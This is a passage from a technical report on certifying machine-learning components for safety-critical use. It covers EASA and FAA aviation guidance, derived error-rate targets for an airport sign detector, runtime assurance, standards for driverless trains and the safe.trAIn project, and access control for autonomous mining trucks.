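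Developers then have to show that their data suit this ODD. A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the ODD, and representative if those conditions occur about as often in the data as in service. These aims conflict when a condition is rare. If snow half covers one sign in a thousand, a representative set of 10,000 signs contains about ten such cases, which is too few for a useful test. Developers can add more snowy signs, but then the average error on the data no longer estimates the error rate in service unless they weight the results to compensate.

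For the trained model, EASA asks for numerical bounds on generalisation, meaning how well performance carries over from the training data to new inputs. It also asks for evidence that the model is robust, so a little noise or an unusual but permitted condition won't make the detector fail. EASA's research project on machine learning approval (MLEAP) looked for practical methods for both and for judging whether data are complete and representative. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects further safety measures where developers can't fully explain the model's internal logic.

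EASA also sorts applications into four levels by the role they leave to people, according to its paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

| AI level | Relationship between the system and people | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorting archived flight data |
| 1 | Helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide | Warning pilots of a No Entry sign |
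| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Braking for the sign while the pilots supervise |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo drone that plans and flies its own route |

These levels don't measure danger, so the DAL still has to come from the hazard assessment. A Level 1 aid that shows pilots the wrong runway could kill more people than a Level 3 drone over empty fields. EASA initially accepts only components at DAL C or below that developers have trained in advance on labelled examples. Being a small part of a larger system doesn't reduce the rigour EASA requires of a network.

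### From a system target to an error rate

EASA's guidance calls for suitable performance limits, but Pai notes that it gives no method for deriving them from the target for the whole system. SMIRK's developers faced the same problem. Pai derives a threshold for the sign detector step by step.

The system may fail to warn, or warn wrongly, no more than once in a thousand flight hours. An earlier safety assessment, which Pai adapts, allows missed signs to cause at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. It assumes that an aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight, so the system may overlook at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of them, or one in 5,000.

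The system has several chances to see each sign. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds the pilot is assumed to need to react, and braking takes another 20 metres. If the detector can first recognise the sign from 85 metres away, 19 metres remain, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. The analysis assumes 12 images in that time, or about ten a second. Pai requires the system to report a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 images, not necessarily in a row, so the system overlooks a sign if the network misses it in seven or more.

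If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of overlooking it is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The formula gives these results:

| Miss rate per image | Signs the system overlooks |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
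| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 260 |
| 40% | 1 in 6 |

A miss rate of 12.4% meets the target exactly, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. If the system relied on a single image, the network could miss only 0.02%. An earlier analysis of the same system allowed a 19% miss rate and required only five detections. With those values, Pai's formula predicts that the system would miss about one sign in 2,500, twice as many as the target permits.

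As with the press, the 10% applies only to a particular mix of inputs. A trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image, so the randomness in its failures comes from the surroundings, which determine the images. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong.

The independence assumption is the weak point, because misses can be concentrated on the same signs. In an invented example, 90% of signs are clean, and the network misses them in 5% of images. The other 10% are worn, and it misses them in 40% of images. The average miss rate of 8.5% satisfies the requirement, but the system overlooks about 16% of the worn signs. That is about 1.6% of all signs, or 80 times the limit.

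Pai acknowledges that successive images depend on each other. He defends the formula for setting requirements but rejects it for verifying them, so the tests have to use realistic sequences and also check the limit for whole encounters. The check on whole encounters is essential because a function that overlooks the worn signs would still pass the test for single images. To support a limit of one in 5,000 with 95% confidence in that check, the developers would need about 15,000 independent encounters without an overlooked sign.

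Pai also calculates how many test samples the developers need to estimate the average miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 10% and 12.4%, and δ to one in a thousand. This requires 26,393 independent samples, and halving ε would require four times as many. Pai describes this as a pessimistic bound. The usual normal approximation would require about 6,800 samples. With either method, twelve images of one sign don't count as twelve independent samples.

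The independence assumption makes even strict targets look achievable. With the same rule of six detections in 12 images, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per encounter would allow the network to miss 2% of images. SMIRK's detector had a lower miss rate than that at close range, but this does not establish that it is fit for a catastrophic hazard, because testing the limit directly at 95% confidence would take three billion encounters.

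The calculation also leaves out false warnings, similar-looking signs, camera faults and disturbed images. Pai considers the requirements too optimistic because they ignore false detections. Still, the method links an acceptable number of failures to a number that developers can test, and it shows the assumptions that connect the two. Pai also departs from established aviation practice by putting the network's errors into the fault tree alongside hardware failures. Braband and Schäbe's proposal for trains does much the same.

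### EASA's drafts and the industry standard

EASA has no general binding rules for learned components yet. It applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules don't cover. The documents differ considerably in status.

| Document | Date | Content | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance on AI levels 1 and 2 | Final guidance, not law |
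| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed rules; comment period closed |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques | Draft; comment period closed |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Requirements for individual areas of aviation | Not yet published in September 2026 |

EASA publishes a notice of proposed amendment (NPA) for comment before it changes its rules. It wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act, whose requirements apply to aircraft through aviation law. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

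Proposed Issue 03 covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the draft until 12 August and describes it as the last concept paper in its current plan. Developers can use the draft to anticipate EASA's future guidance, but Issue 2 remains the latest finished version.

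The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, and will publish it as both ARP6983 and ED-324. It fits between ARP4754 and DO-178C, which stay as they are. The first edition covers aircraft and air traffic control up to DAL C, and applies only to models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It leaves out information security and human factors.

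The committee has repeatedly needed more time. A first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. After a public consultation in August, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

According to the 2025 presentation, a deployed model is software, and like other software it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but safety in machine learning also depends on performance thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are compatible if the requirement itself permits errors. For example, a sign detector that misses 8% of images is correct if the limit is 10%. Much of the safety argument then depends on the threshold, which someone has to derive, as Pai does. He discussed this work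 with committee members, and parts of it have informed the draft.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA starts with individual applications and expects general standards to follow. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap keeps the existing safety framework where it still works and begins with functions whose failure would do little harm. Initial approvals cover only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. For each new kind of design, the FAA and the applicant agree on suitable evidence in a document called an issue paper.

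Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is DAL D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could satisfy its rules.

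Besides its low DAL, this first case was favourable because the network imitates an existing algorithm. Developers can in principle use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, even if slowly, and search the whole ODD for large errors. They can't do this for a network that interprets camera images of airports, because nobody has an algorithm that gives the right answer for every image.

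EASA and the FAA both take part in the work on ED-324 but have different concerns about it. EASA's main concern is that the standard will arrive too late to support its new rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and has too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to show how large the model's errors are, how certain that estimate is, how much small changes in the input affect the output, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Its objection resembles the one made against regulating software through process alone, but it is stronger for a learned component because a careful process can still produce a network that fails on worn signs.

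Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that manufacturers may have to certify the same product twice if the authorities don't agree. They work for companies that would pay for the duplication, so they have an interest in a single procedure. The FAA had no draft certification policy of any kind open for comment on 28 September 2026, according to its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*.

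### Runtime assurance under ASTM F3269

Learning assurance is meant to establish how well the network performs, while runtime assurance limits the harm the network can do if it performs badly. The standards organisation ASTM International describes runtime assurance in ASTM F3269, which it first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft.

In this design, engineers can use a complex function, such as a learned flight planner, without assuring it to the level the hazard would normally require. A simple monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit. If it is, a switch disconnects the complex function and hands control to a recovery function, which performs a simple manoeuvre. Engineers develop the monitor, switch and recovery function with conventional methods.

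Consider an invented example in which a learned planner flies a drone over a solar farm. The drone must not cross the fence, because people live on the other side. The monitor has to intervene at a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a) + m

from the fence. Here v is the speed, t is the time the system needs to react, a is the deceleration and m is a margin for position error. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared and a margin of 5 metres, d is 48.5 metres. The engineers round this up to 50. The planner can then choose any route it likes, and its training data no longer matter for this hazard.

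But the engineers still rely on several assumptions. The position measurement must be right to within 5 metres, and the stored map must show the fence in the right place. The drone must brake as hard as they assumed. If a tailwind reduces the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 67 metres and can end up 17 metres beyond the fence. If the planner and the monitor share a computer, the planner must not be able to delay the monitor or block the switch. Hovering must also be safe until someone brings the drone back.

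A safety case still relies on the planner's quality unless it assumes that the planner heads for the fence all the time. Suppose the planner heads for the fence once in ten hours and the protective functions fail in one of 100,000 interventions. The drone then crosses the fence about once in a million hours. If a retrained planner heads for the fence ten times as often, the drone also crosses it ten times as often.

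The monitor protects people only from the hazards it checks for. In this example, the drone can still hit a technician inside the fence. To prevent that, the monitor would have to detect people, which may require another learned component. Similarly, a monitor in the braking system can't detect that the network has missed a sign unless it has information about the sign from another source, such as an airport map combined with satellite positioning. But a monitor with that information could issue the warning itself, and the network would be useful mainly for signs missing from the map.

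Recovery is also harder for some aircraft than for others. A small drone can hover or land, but an airliner has to keep flying, so its recovery function must bring it to a stable state from which the pilots or another system can take over. The F-16 fighter has a recovery system that acts only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system takes control, rolls the wings level and climbs. In this arrangement, the pilot takes the place of the complex function that nobody can fully assure.

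Runtime assurance could in theory allow a learned function in a DAL A or B system, with the monitor and recovery function developed to that level. EASA does not automatically lower the level for a component inside a larger system, so the developer would have to justify a lower level for the network based on the monitor's independence and coverage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risk but still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

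### What has been certified

The most advanced applications are aids for pilots. Daedalean sought approval at DAL C for PilotEye, which detects other aircraft in camera images, and for Ailumina Vista, a helicopter version. According to AIN (2025), the authorities had completed two of four audits by June 2025, and Daedalean expected certification by the end of that year. In August 2025, the drone manufacturer Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean. AOPA, the American association of private pilots, reported that Destinus planned to use the technology in its unmanned aircraft.

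No approval of either product appears to have been announced. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, research and proposed rules among its recent results, but no certified product. Collins has an approved issue paper that settles how to demonstrate compliance for its cruising altitude function, but the equipment containing the function needs its own approval, and Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report one.

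There is therefore no confirmed case of a learned function certified for a safety-critical task in a civil aircraft. At DAL A and B, where a failure can kill people directly, developers have no agreed requirements to meet. EASA doesn't yet accept learned components at these levels, and the first edition of ED-324 will not cover either level.

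## Driverless trains on closed and open track

Driverless trains have carried passengers for more than ten years, mainly on metro lines where tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the rails. Their safety depends on conventional signalling. A regional train on open track can meet a fallen tree, a car or a child, so a driver watches the track ahead. Developers want machine-learning components to take over that task. However, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that railways still use AI only in functions that are not safety-critical.

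### Grades of automation

Two international standards for urban railways, IEC 62290 and IEC 62267, use grades of automation (GoA). The table follows the definitions in *Safe.trAIn*, an article by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, and adds who or what watches the track.

| Grade | On board | Watching the track |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | A driver drives on sight, without automation | The driver |
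| GoA 1 | A driver drives, and automatic protection can brake | The driver |
| GoA 2 | The train runs by itself between stops; the driver starts it and operates the doors | The driver |
| GoA 3 | An attendant operates the doors and can take over | Barriers or automatic detection |
| GoA 4 | No staff; a control centre can intervene | Barriers or automatic detection |

IEC 62267 contains safety requirements for GoA 3 and GoA 4 on urban lines with dedicated track. It covers hazards that drivers used to handle, such as a person on the track, and the safeguards that can replace the driver.

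### How a closed metro line works

Metro signalling keeps trains apart, traditionally by dividing the line into sections. The interlocking (the equipment that controls points and signals) lets a train into a section only if the section is empty and the points are locked. Automatic train protection calculates the highest speed at which the train can still stop before the end of its permitted route, and brakes if the train exceeds that speed. In the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 functions and door control is SIL 3, according to an analysis that *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* cites. Programmers can specify all of these functions in advance because a section is either occupied or empty.

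The signalling doesn't detect a person on the rails, so the operator has to keep people off the track. Platform doors open only when a train is standing behind them. Some stations instead use sensors beside the platform that stop approaching trains when something falls onto the track. Like the light curtain on the press, these sensors don't have to distinguish a person from a suitcase, since either is a reason to stop.

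These barriers can fail. A door can jam open, or a maintenance worker can leave a tool on the track. But engineers can specify and test a door lock with ordinary methods, and the line needs no component that recognises people.

This arrangement would be hard to copy on regional railways because their lines are long, trees grow beside them, and level crossings let cars and pedestrians onto the track.

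### What the rail standards say about machine learning

In Europe, EN 50126 covers the life cycle of a railway system, from the first concept to decommissioning, and how engineers set requirements for its reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling systems. EN 50716 covers software. In 2023 it replaced both EN 50128 and a related standard for software on trains.

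According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), EN 50128 described AI as a way to forecast and correct faults and accepted it only at SIL 0, below the four safety integrity levels. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report of an assessor at TÜV Rheinland, shows that EN 50716 has a row specifically for AI and machine learning. The row marks these techniques as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation at the lowest level, now called basic integrity. An annex explains that researchers are working on ways to verify machine learning, but no generally accepted practice exists yet.

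EN 50716 is stricter than IEC 61508, which makes no recommendation at SIL 1. EN 50716 also names machine learning explicitly, which rules out the narrow reading that Braband and Schäbe propose for IEC 61508.

Developers may still depart from the recommendation if they justify doing so for their application. Röhrig points out that the justification has to cover more than this row, because a learned component also fails to meet many of the standard's requirements on activities and documents. Developers can take measures from ISO/IEC TR 5469 or adapt ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document. They then have to show in each project that the measures are effective enough for the required SIL. EN 50126 and EN 50129 apply unchanged to the train as a whole.

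### Why a train has to see so far ahead

A car can steer around an obstacle, but a train can only stop. A useful detector therefore has to work at distances greater than the stopping distance, as CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, a summary of EU-funded research, explains. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes take full effect, and a is the deceleration. Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a is much smaller than for a car. The table assumes that t is 2 seconds and that a is 0.8 metres per second squared on a good rail and 0.5 on a slippery one. The last column gives the height of an adult in the image from a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, when the adult is at the good-rail stopping distance.

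| Speed | Good rail | Slippery rail | Height of an adult in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 99 m | 146 m | 66 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 761 m | 1,178 m | 9 pixels |

With the same delay, a car braking hard from 120 km/h on a dry road would stop in about 136 metres. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, has to detect pedestrians within 80 metres, but this train would need more than that to stop even from 40 km/h.

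The *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) emphasises that a train, unlike a car, also has to establish whether an object is on its own track. In the paper's example, the two rails are only about 7 pixels apart at 761 metres, so a small error in locating the track can make a person on the platform appear to be on the rails, or the reverse. A lens with a narrower view would enlarge both the person and the track but show less of a curve. Where a bend or a bridge pier blocks the view, no sensor on the train can cover the full stopping distance.

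Human drivers face the same limits, especially at night, so railways already accept that a train will sometimes hit an obstacle its driver saw too late.

### The safe.trAIn project

Between January 2022 and March 2025, the German research project safe.trAIn studied how a driverless regional train could use learned obstacle detection and how its developers could argue that it was safe. Siemens led the 16 partners, which included research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV companies as assessors.

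The project had two use cases: detecting people on the track, and detecting objects heavy enough to endanger the train's passengers, such as trees, rocks, vehicles and landslides. Under the German rule book, drivers must look for irregularities that could endanger the train. Zeller (2025) says in the project's keynote presentation, *safe.trAIn*, that the public would probably also expect a driverless train to protect people on the track.

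Rules for human drivers assume common sense, so the developers had to replace notions such as "a safe distance" with numbers. For example, they had to specify how far away the system must detect an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes how they also divided the space ahead of the train into three zones. In the outermost zone, the system only tracks objects. In the warning zone, which is closer to the space the train will pass through, it prepares to react. Any object in the danger zone triggers an immediate response, unless the operator has put it on a list of things the train may ignore.

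The ODD covers weather, light, geography, infrastructure and other traffic. Outside favourable conditions such as clear daylight, the train has to slow down, get additional human supervision or end automatic operation. The team kept the ODD in a machine-readable form so that requirements, training data, tests and runtime monitors could all refer to the same description. The first version of the system dealt only with people on the track in ideal conditions. Later versions added sensor fusion and monitors, and also dealt with large obstacles.

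### A target taken from human drivers

The EU's Common Safety Method for railways lets developers compare a new system with an existing one. The safe.trAIn project used the human driver as the reference. Meller and colleagues cite a 1993 dissertation that puts a driver's probability of error at 1%. The project's own event-tree analysis also gave 1%. An event tree follows the possible consequences of an event, such as a tree falling on the track, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch.

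Regional trains meet dangerous obstacles less than once a year, so the project measured failures per encounter rather than per hour:

Failure probability = 1 − recall = missed obstacles / all obstacles

Recall is the share of real obstacles that the system detects. The project equated the 1% target with SIL 2. For functions that are rarely used, SIL 2 covers failure rates from one in 1,000 uses to one in 100, so the target is at the weakest end of the level.

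A fleet of 500 trains, each meeting one dangerous obstacle a year, would then miss about five a year. That may be no worse than human drivers, provided the 1993 figure still applies and covers the same kinds of encounter. A later German project, ATO-Sense, used simulators to measure how reliably and quickly drivers notice obstacles.

Supporting the target with 95% confidence would take 299 independent encounters without a miss, because a system that misses 1% of obstacles has about a 5% chance of detecting 299 in a row. Pai's detector for airport signs needed about 15,000. But a single train would take some 300 years to meet 299 obstacles in service, so developers have to stage the encounters or simulate them. They also have to vary the obstacles and conditions, because a detector could pass 299 tests with adults in daylight and still overlook a child at dusk or a dark rock.

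Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. A detector that reported an obstacle in every image would have perfect recall but would keep the train stopped permanently. At ten images a second, a detector that wrongly stops the train once in a million images would do so about every 28 hours of running. The developers therefore need a separate limit on false alarms.

### The argument for the detector

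The design uses one network to mark the track in camera images and others to look for people and large objects. A learned detector and a conventional one both process laser-scanner data. Satellite positioning and a digital map add information about where the track runs, and a fusion step combines the results.

Such redundancy can relax the requirement on each detector. If two independent detectors each miss 10% of obstacles, both miss the same one only 1% of the time. But if dense fog blinds both and 5% of encounters happen in fog, the system misses about 6% of obstacles. Excluding fog from the ODD would solve this only if the train could reliably recognise fog.

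Besides redundancy, the safety case relied on controlled development processes, tests, monitoring in operation and an understanding of why the system produces its results. To look for gaps, the project used a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels or poor performance in unusual cases. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on the track detector. For each concern, the team sets goals for the application, derives checkable requirements, and chooses measurements and countermeasures that provide the evidence. As an invented example, a requirement for inaccurate labels might be that reviewers find a misplaced rail label in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen training images.

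The thresholds remain difficult to set. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) says experts have to choose them by judgement because it may be unclear how much a given weakness affects the safety of the whole train.

The team used heat maps to show which parts of an image most influenced a network's result, and measured how much the marked area overlapped with the track. Another method tests how strongly a network responds to a concept that people have chosen. "Vehicle on the rails" and "person on the rails" received identical scores, and Zeller concludes that the network was responding to a context they share. The bear detector relied on snow in a similar way. A network that depends mainly on the surroundings may fail to detect a person in an unfamiliar setting.

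Fraunhofer IKS also developed PROWL, a monitor for unfamiliar objects. It stores typical features of each kind of object in the ODD and flags anything that matches none of them. In a demonstration, it flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD used for the test. A train should stop for a trolley on the rails, but it would be useless if it stopped for every signal box, so the ODD needs a nearly complete list of harmless objects.

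### What the tests showed and what remained undone

The team tested mainly in simulation because test runs on a working railway are expensive and hard to arrange. Test data arrived late, which was one reason for extending the project by three months. Siemens Mobility had planned to show how a safety case would work without completing one.

Röhrig reviewed the example safety case for TÜV Rheinland. In the first tests, the system did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use, although Röhrig does not report a measured recall to compare with the required 99%. Much of the safety case was also unconvincing. The project had not adequately justified its acceptance criteria and thresholds, and the tests were too weak to show that their results were representative and statistically significant. Röhrig still considers the method promising if developers apply it more thoroughly. The criticism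 is somewhat more credible because TÜV Rheinland was a partner in the project and had little reason to play down its success.

The project's participants disagree about parts of the evidence. Zeller and Schnitzer think existing methods are enough to deal with a lack of explainability, whereas Röhrig objects that the heat maps depend heavily on subjective interpretation. Siemens Mobility presents the different detection routes as a central feature of the design. According to Röhrig, the project considered such diversity but didn't implement it, and it is unclear whether the combined system performs better than its parts.

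Zeller and Schnitzer name four concerns that the project could not show to be under control:

- **Synthetic data.** The team found no adequate way to show that the difference between simulated and real images does no harm.
- **Unusual cases.** Developers need a method to find the rare cases within the ODD and a dependable detector for those outside it.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not work on showing that the model's uncertainty was acceptably low.
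- **Data drift.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions in service have changed, but nobody applied them to this train.

These are also the concerns that matter most on open track, where the train meets situations missing from its training data. The project didn't examine the software tools used for training either, although an error in such a tool can affect the finished network without anyone noticing.

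Röhrig describes a change to the safety case. Under EN 50129, developers are expected to prevent systematic faults or find them by analysis, but many faults in a trained network appear only in tests, and the developers may be unable to correct one without causing others. The project therefore added a "Section 2½" to the technical safety report for dangerous malfunctions that are known but not fixed. An assessor can't check this section against a fixed rule and has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable in this application.

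### Trials and specifications in 2025 and 2026

The project AutomatedTrain has a narrower task. Its trains run without passengers between a terminus and the sidings where they are parked, at no more than 40 km/h. Drivers currently make these trips on sight. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail sector's digitalisation programme, the European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises the whole trip in the project, so the obstacle detector doesn't have to prevent collisions with other trains. In the braking example, the lower speed reduces the stopping distance from 761 metres to 99.

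Digitale Schiene Deutschland lists six laser scanners, seven colour cameras, three radars, eight ultrasonic sensors and two infrared cameras, and requires them and their software to perform at least as well as a driver. After a year of laboratory tests, the partners began installing the system on two trains. They planned to present the results at the InnoTrans trade fair in September 2026, according to the trade journal Eisenbahningenieur (2025).

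Another German project, ARTE, addressed branch lines without ETCS. *Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (Deine Bahn, 2025) describes how Alstom, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Technical University of Berlin developed and tested equipment that detects signals and obstacles for existing regional trains, along with a remote control system. On these lines the equipment must recognise trackside signals as well as obstacles, so a perception error could also send the train towards another train.

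safe.trAIn produced two German specifications, both published by 2025. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe an ODD for rail. They give developers and assessors a common language, but not a recognised way to show that a detector satisfies SIL 2. Röhrig considers the project's procedure too specific to its application to become a standard yet. A project for the German rail research centre DZSF is adapting the car industry's scenario-based tests to automated trains. In May 2026, it was still deriving scenarios and building a tool to generate test values, according to EI (2026).

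### When a train should not stop

AutomatedTrain's empty trains can stop almost anywhere without harming anyone. Trains with passengers can usually stop safely too, so a train, unlike an airliner, can stop whenever its detector's output is uncertain. The signalling registers the stopped train's section of track as occupied and so keeps the following train out. A robotaxi that stops in traffic has no equivalent system to keep the vehicles behind it away.

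Stopping can be dangerous if a train is on fire in a tunnel. Smoke accumulates, passengers may have to leave along a narrow walkway, and rescuers need time to reach them. Railways therefore try to bring a burning train to the next station or out of the tunnel before stopping, and on many trains the driver can override a passenger's emergency brake to do so. At GoA 4, software or a control centre has to decide whether to keep going, and there are no staff on board to lead people out. A long stop in the open is also risky because impatient passengers may force the doors and climb down onto a neighbouring track.

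A learned detector complicates the tunnel case because smoke makes the camera images unfamiliar, and a runtime monitor that brakes for unfamiliar images could trap a burning train in the tunnel. Engineers could disable this braking when the map shows the train in a tunnel and a fire alarm is active, but the train would then continue with poor vision, perhaps towards passengers who had left another train. On a closed metro line, the signalling can still detect which sections are occupied when there is smoke, and the control centre can halt other trains before anyone walks onto the track.

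## Driverless haul trucks in closed mines

A surface mine is easier to close off than a regional railway but harder than a metro tunnel. The mining company owns the land, builds the roads and decides who may enter, yet it can't keep everyone away from its driverless trucks. Excavators still have an operator in the cab, and water carts, road graders and mechanics use the same roads as the trucks. Komatsu's most common driverless model carries 290 tonnes. The company began selling the technology in 2008 and commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in 2026, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026). LM Neuquén's *Así son los enormes camiones autónomos que cambian la minería* reports that GlobalData analysts counted 3,832 such trucks from all makers in July 2025, 84% more than a year earlier.

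### How a mine keeps people and trucks apart

Driverless trucks work in an autonomous zone with signs along its edge and a few controlled entrances. They follow stored routes, find their position by satellite and get their instructions from a central traffic system. The zone's boundary keeps other vehicles out as well as keeping the trucks in, whereas a robotaxi's geofence only restricts the robotaxi.

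The traffic system can keep two vehicles apart only if it has both their positions, so each staffed vehicle in the zone carries a transmitter that reports its location. This takes a lot of equipment. At BHP's South Flank mine, 41 driverless trucks work around about 185 other machines, according to AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities*. The mining company Fortescue told Australia's Mining Monthly that it allows only specially fitted vehicles and people trained to operate them into the zone, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*.

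Procedures differ between mines, but a light vehicle typically enters as follows:

1. The driver completes training for the zone. The vehicle has a transmitter, a screen that shows nearby trucks and their assigned paths, and a device that stops the trucks in an emergency.
2. At the entrance, the driver checks this equipment and asks the control room for permission by radio.
3. The controller checks that the vehicle appears in the right place on the map and lets it in.
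4. The traffic system projects a "safety bubble" around the vehicle, which moves with it. Trucks slow down or stop rather than enter the bubble.
5. If someone needs to approach a truck on foot, the control room first suspends the truck so that it can't restart by itself. The person checks the lights that show its operating mode before walking up to it.
6. The driver reports to the control room on leaving the zone.

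The bubble has to allow for outdated position reports. In a hypothetical example, a truck travels at 40 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 42 metres to stop. A light vehicle at 60 km/h covers 17 metres between position reports sent a second apart. If its radio fails, it could be 83 metres from its last known position after five seconds, and the uncertainty keeps growing. A truck therefore stops when it or a nearby staffed vehicle loses contact with the system.

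Entry rules work only if people follow them, in conventional mines as well as autonomous ones. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (2015) describes supervisors who drove into a restricted single-lane area of a conventional mine at night without following the entry procedure. An empty haul truck had just passed, so they assumed it was safe, and a loaded one hit them at about 20 km/h. In an autonomous zone, a transmitter would have made their vehicle visible to the traffic system even without the radio call. Without a transmitter, only the truck's own sensors could have detected it.

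### Rules for the machine and the site

ISO 17757 is the international safety standard for driverless and partly driverless machines in mining and earthmoving. It covers the machines and the systems and infrastructure they depend on, including hardware and software (ISO, 2019). It leaves out ordinary remote control and the general hazards of mining machinery, which other standards cover. ISO reviewed the 2019 edition in 2024 and confirmed it unchanged.

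The standard introduced the formal concept of an autonomous operating zone, where driverless machines may work alongside people and staffed machines if the system monitors them. Access control keeps out unmonitored people and machines. *An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines* (Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen, 2020) contrasts this approach with the one for driverless trucks in factories, which relies on sensors that detect people. In areas restricted to authorised staff, a factory truck may travel at up to 1.2 metres per second if it can detect people ahead and 0.3 metres per second if it can't, whereas a haul truck at 40 km/h travels at 11 metres per second.

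Tiusanen and colleagues also found that safety standards for such machines mostly address manufacturers and neglect the responsibilities of the worksite. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, then the state's mining regulator, had already covered these in its code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). The code divides the work between the companies that build a driverless system and the mine that operates it. The builder states how the system performs and what risks remain. The mine trains its staff, controls access and checks any equipment it supplies itself, such as radios and positioning systems. Before it introduces driverless machines, it has to send the regulator a plan that describes the zone, the layers of protection and the system's limitations.

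Under the code, a driverless operation should be at least as safe as a conventional one, even when communication with the control system fails. The code recommends keeping driverless and staffed vehicles apart where possible and suggests separate roads for light vehicles. A mine operator may use another method if it is at least as safe, but courts can treat the code as evidence of what the operator should have known and done.

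The regulator has since begun revising the code to reflect newer safety law and technology, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. WorkSafe WA's web page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, last updated in February 2025, still presented the original version. A newer code covers roads and traffic at all the state's mines, including haul road design, speed and the separation of vehicles from pedestrians (Inside State Government's *New Code of Practice released for WA mining sector safety*).

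### How little depends on learned components

The industry gives machine learning little credit as a safety measure. *System Safety for Autonomous Mining*, a 2021 white paper from the Global Mining Guidelines Group, says a mine is unlikely to be able to claim a significant reduction in risk for "non-deterministic" software, its term for machine learning and other software that makes decisions through complex processing of sensor data. The reduction then has to come from independent deterministic software or from mechanical and administrative controls.

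Suppose a mine has to make collisions with light vehicles a thousand times less likely. If its safety case can't count any risk reduction from a learned vehicle detector, the transmitters, traffic system, brakes and entry rules have to achieve the whole reduction, even though the detector may still prevent accidents.

The white paper describes the usual lack of suitable standards and verification methods. It also says that obstacle avoidance has to suit the objects and locations at each mine, so test results from one site may not be valid at another. Employees of BHP and Rio Tinto led the project, and Caterpillar, Komatsu and the Western Australian regulator took part. However, the paper is educational and did not go through the group's formal vote for guidelines.

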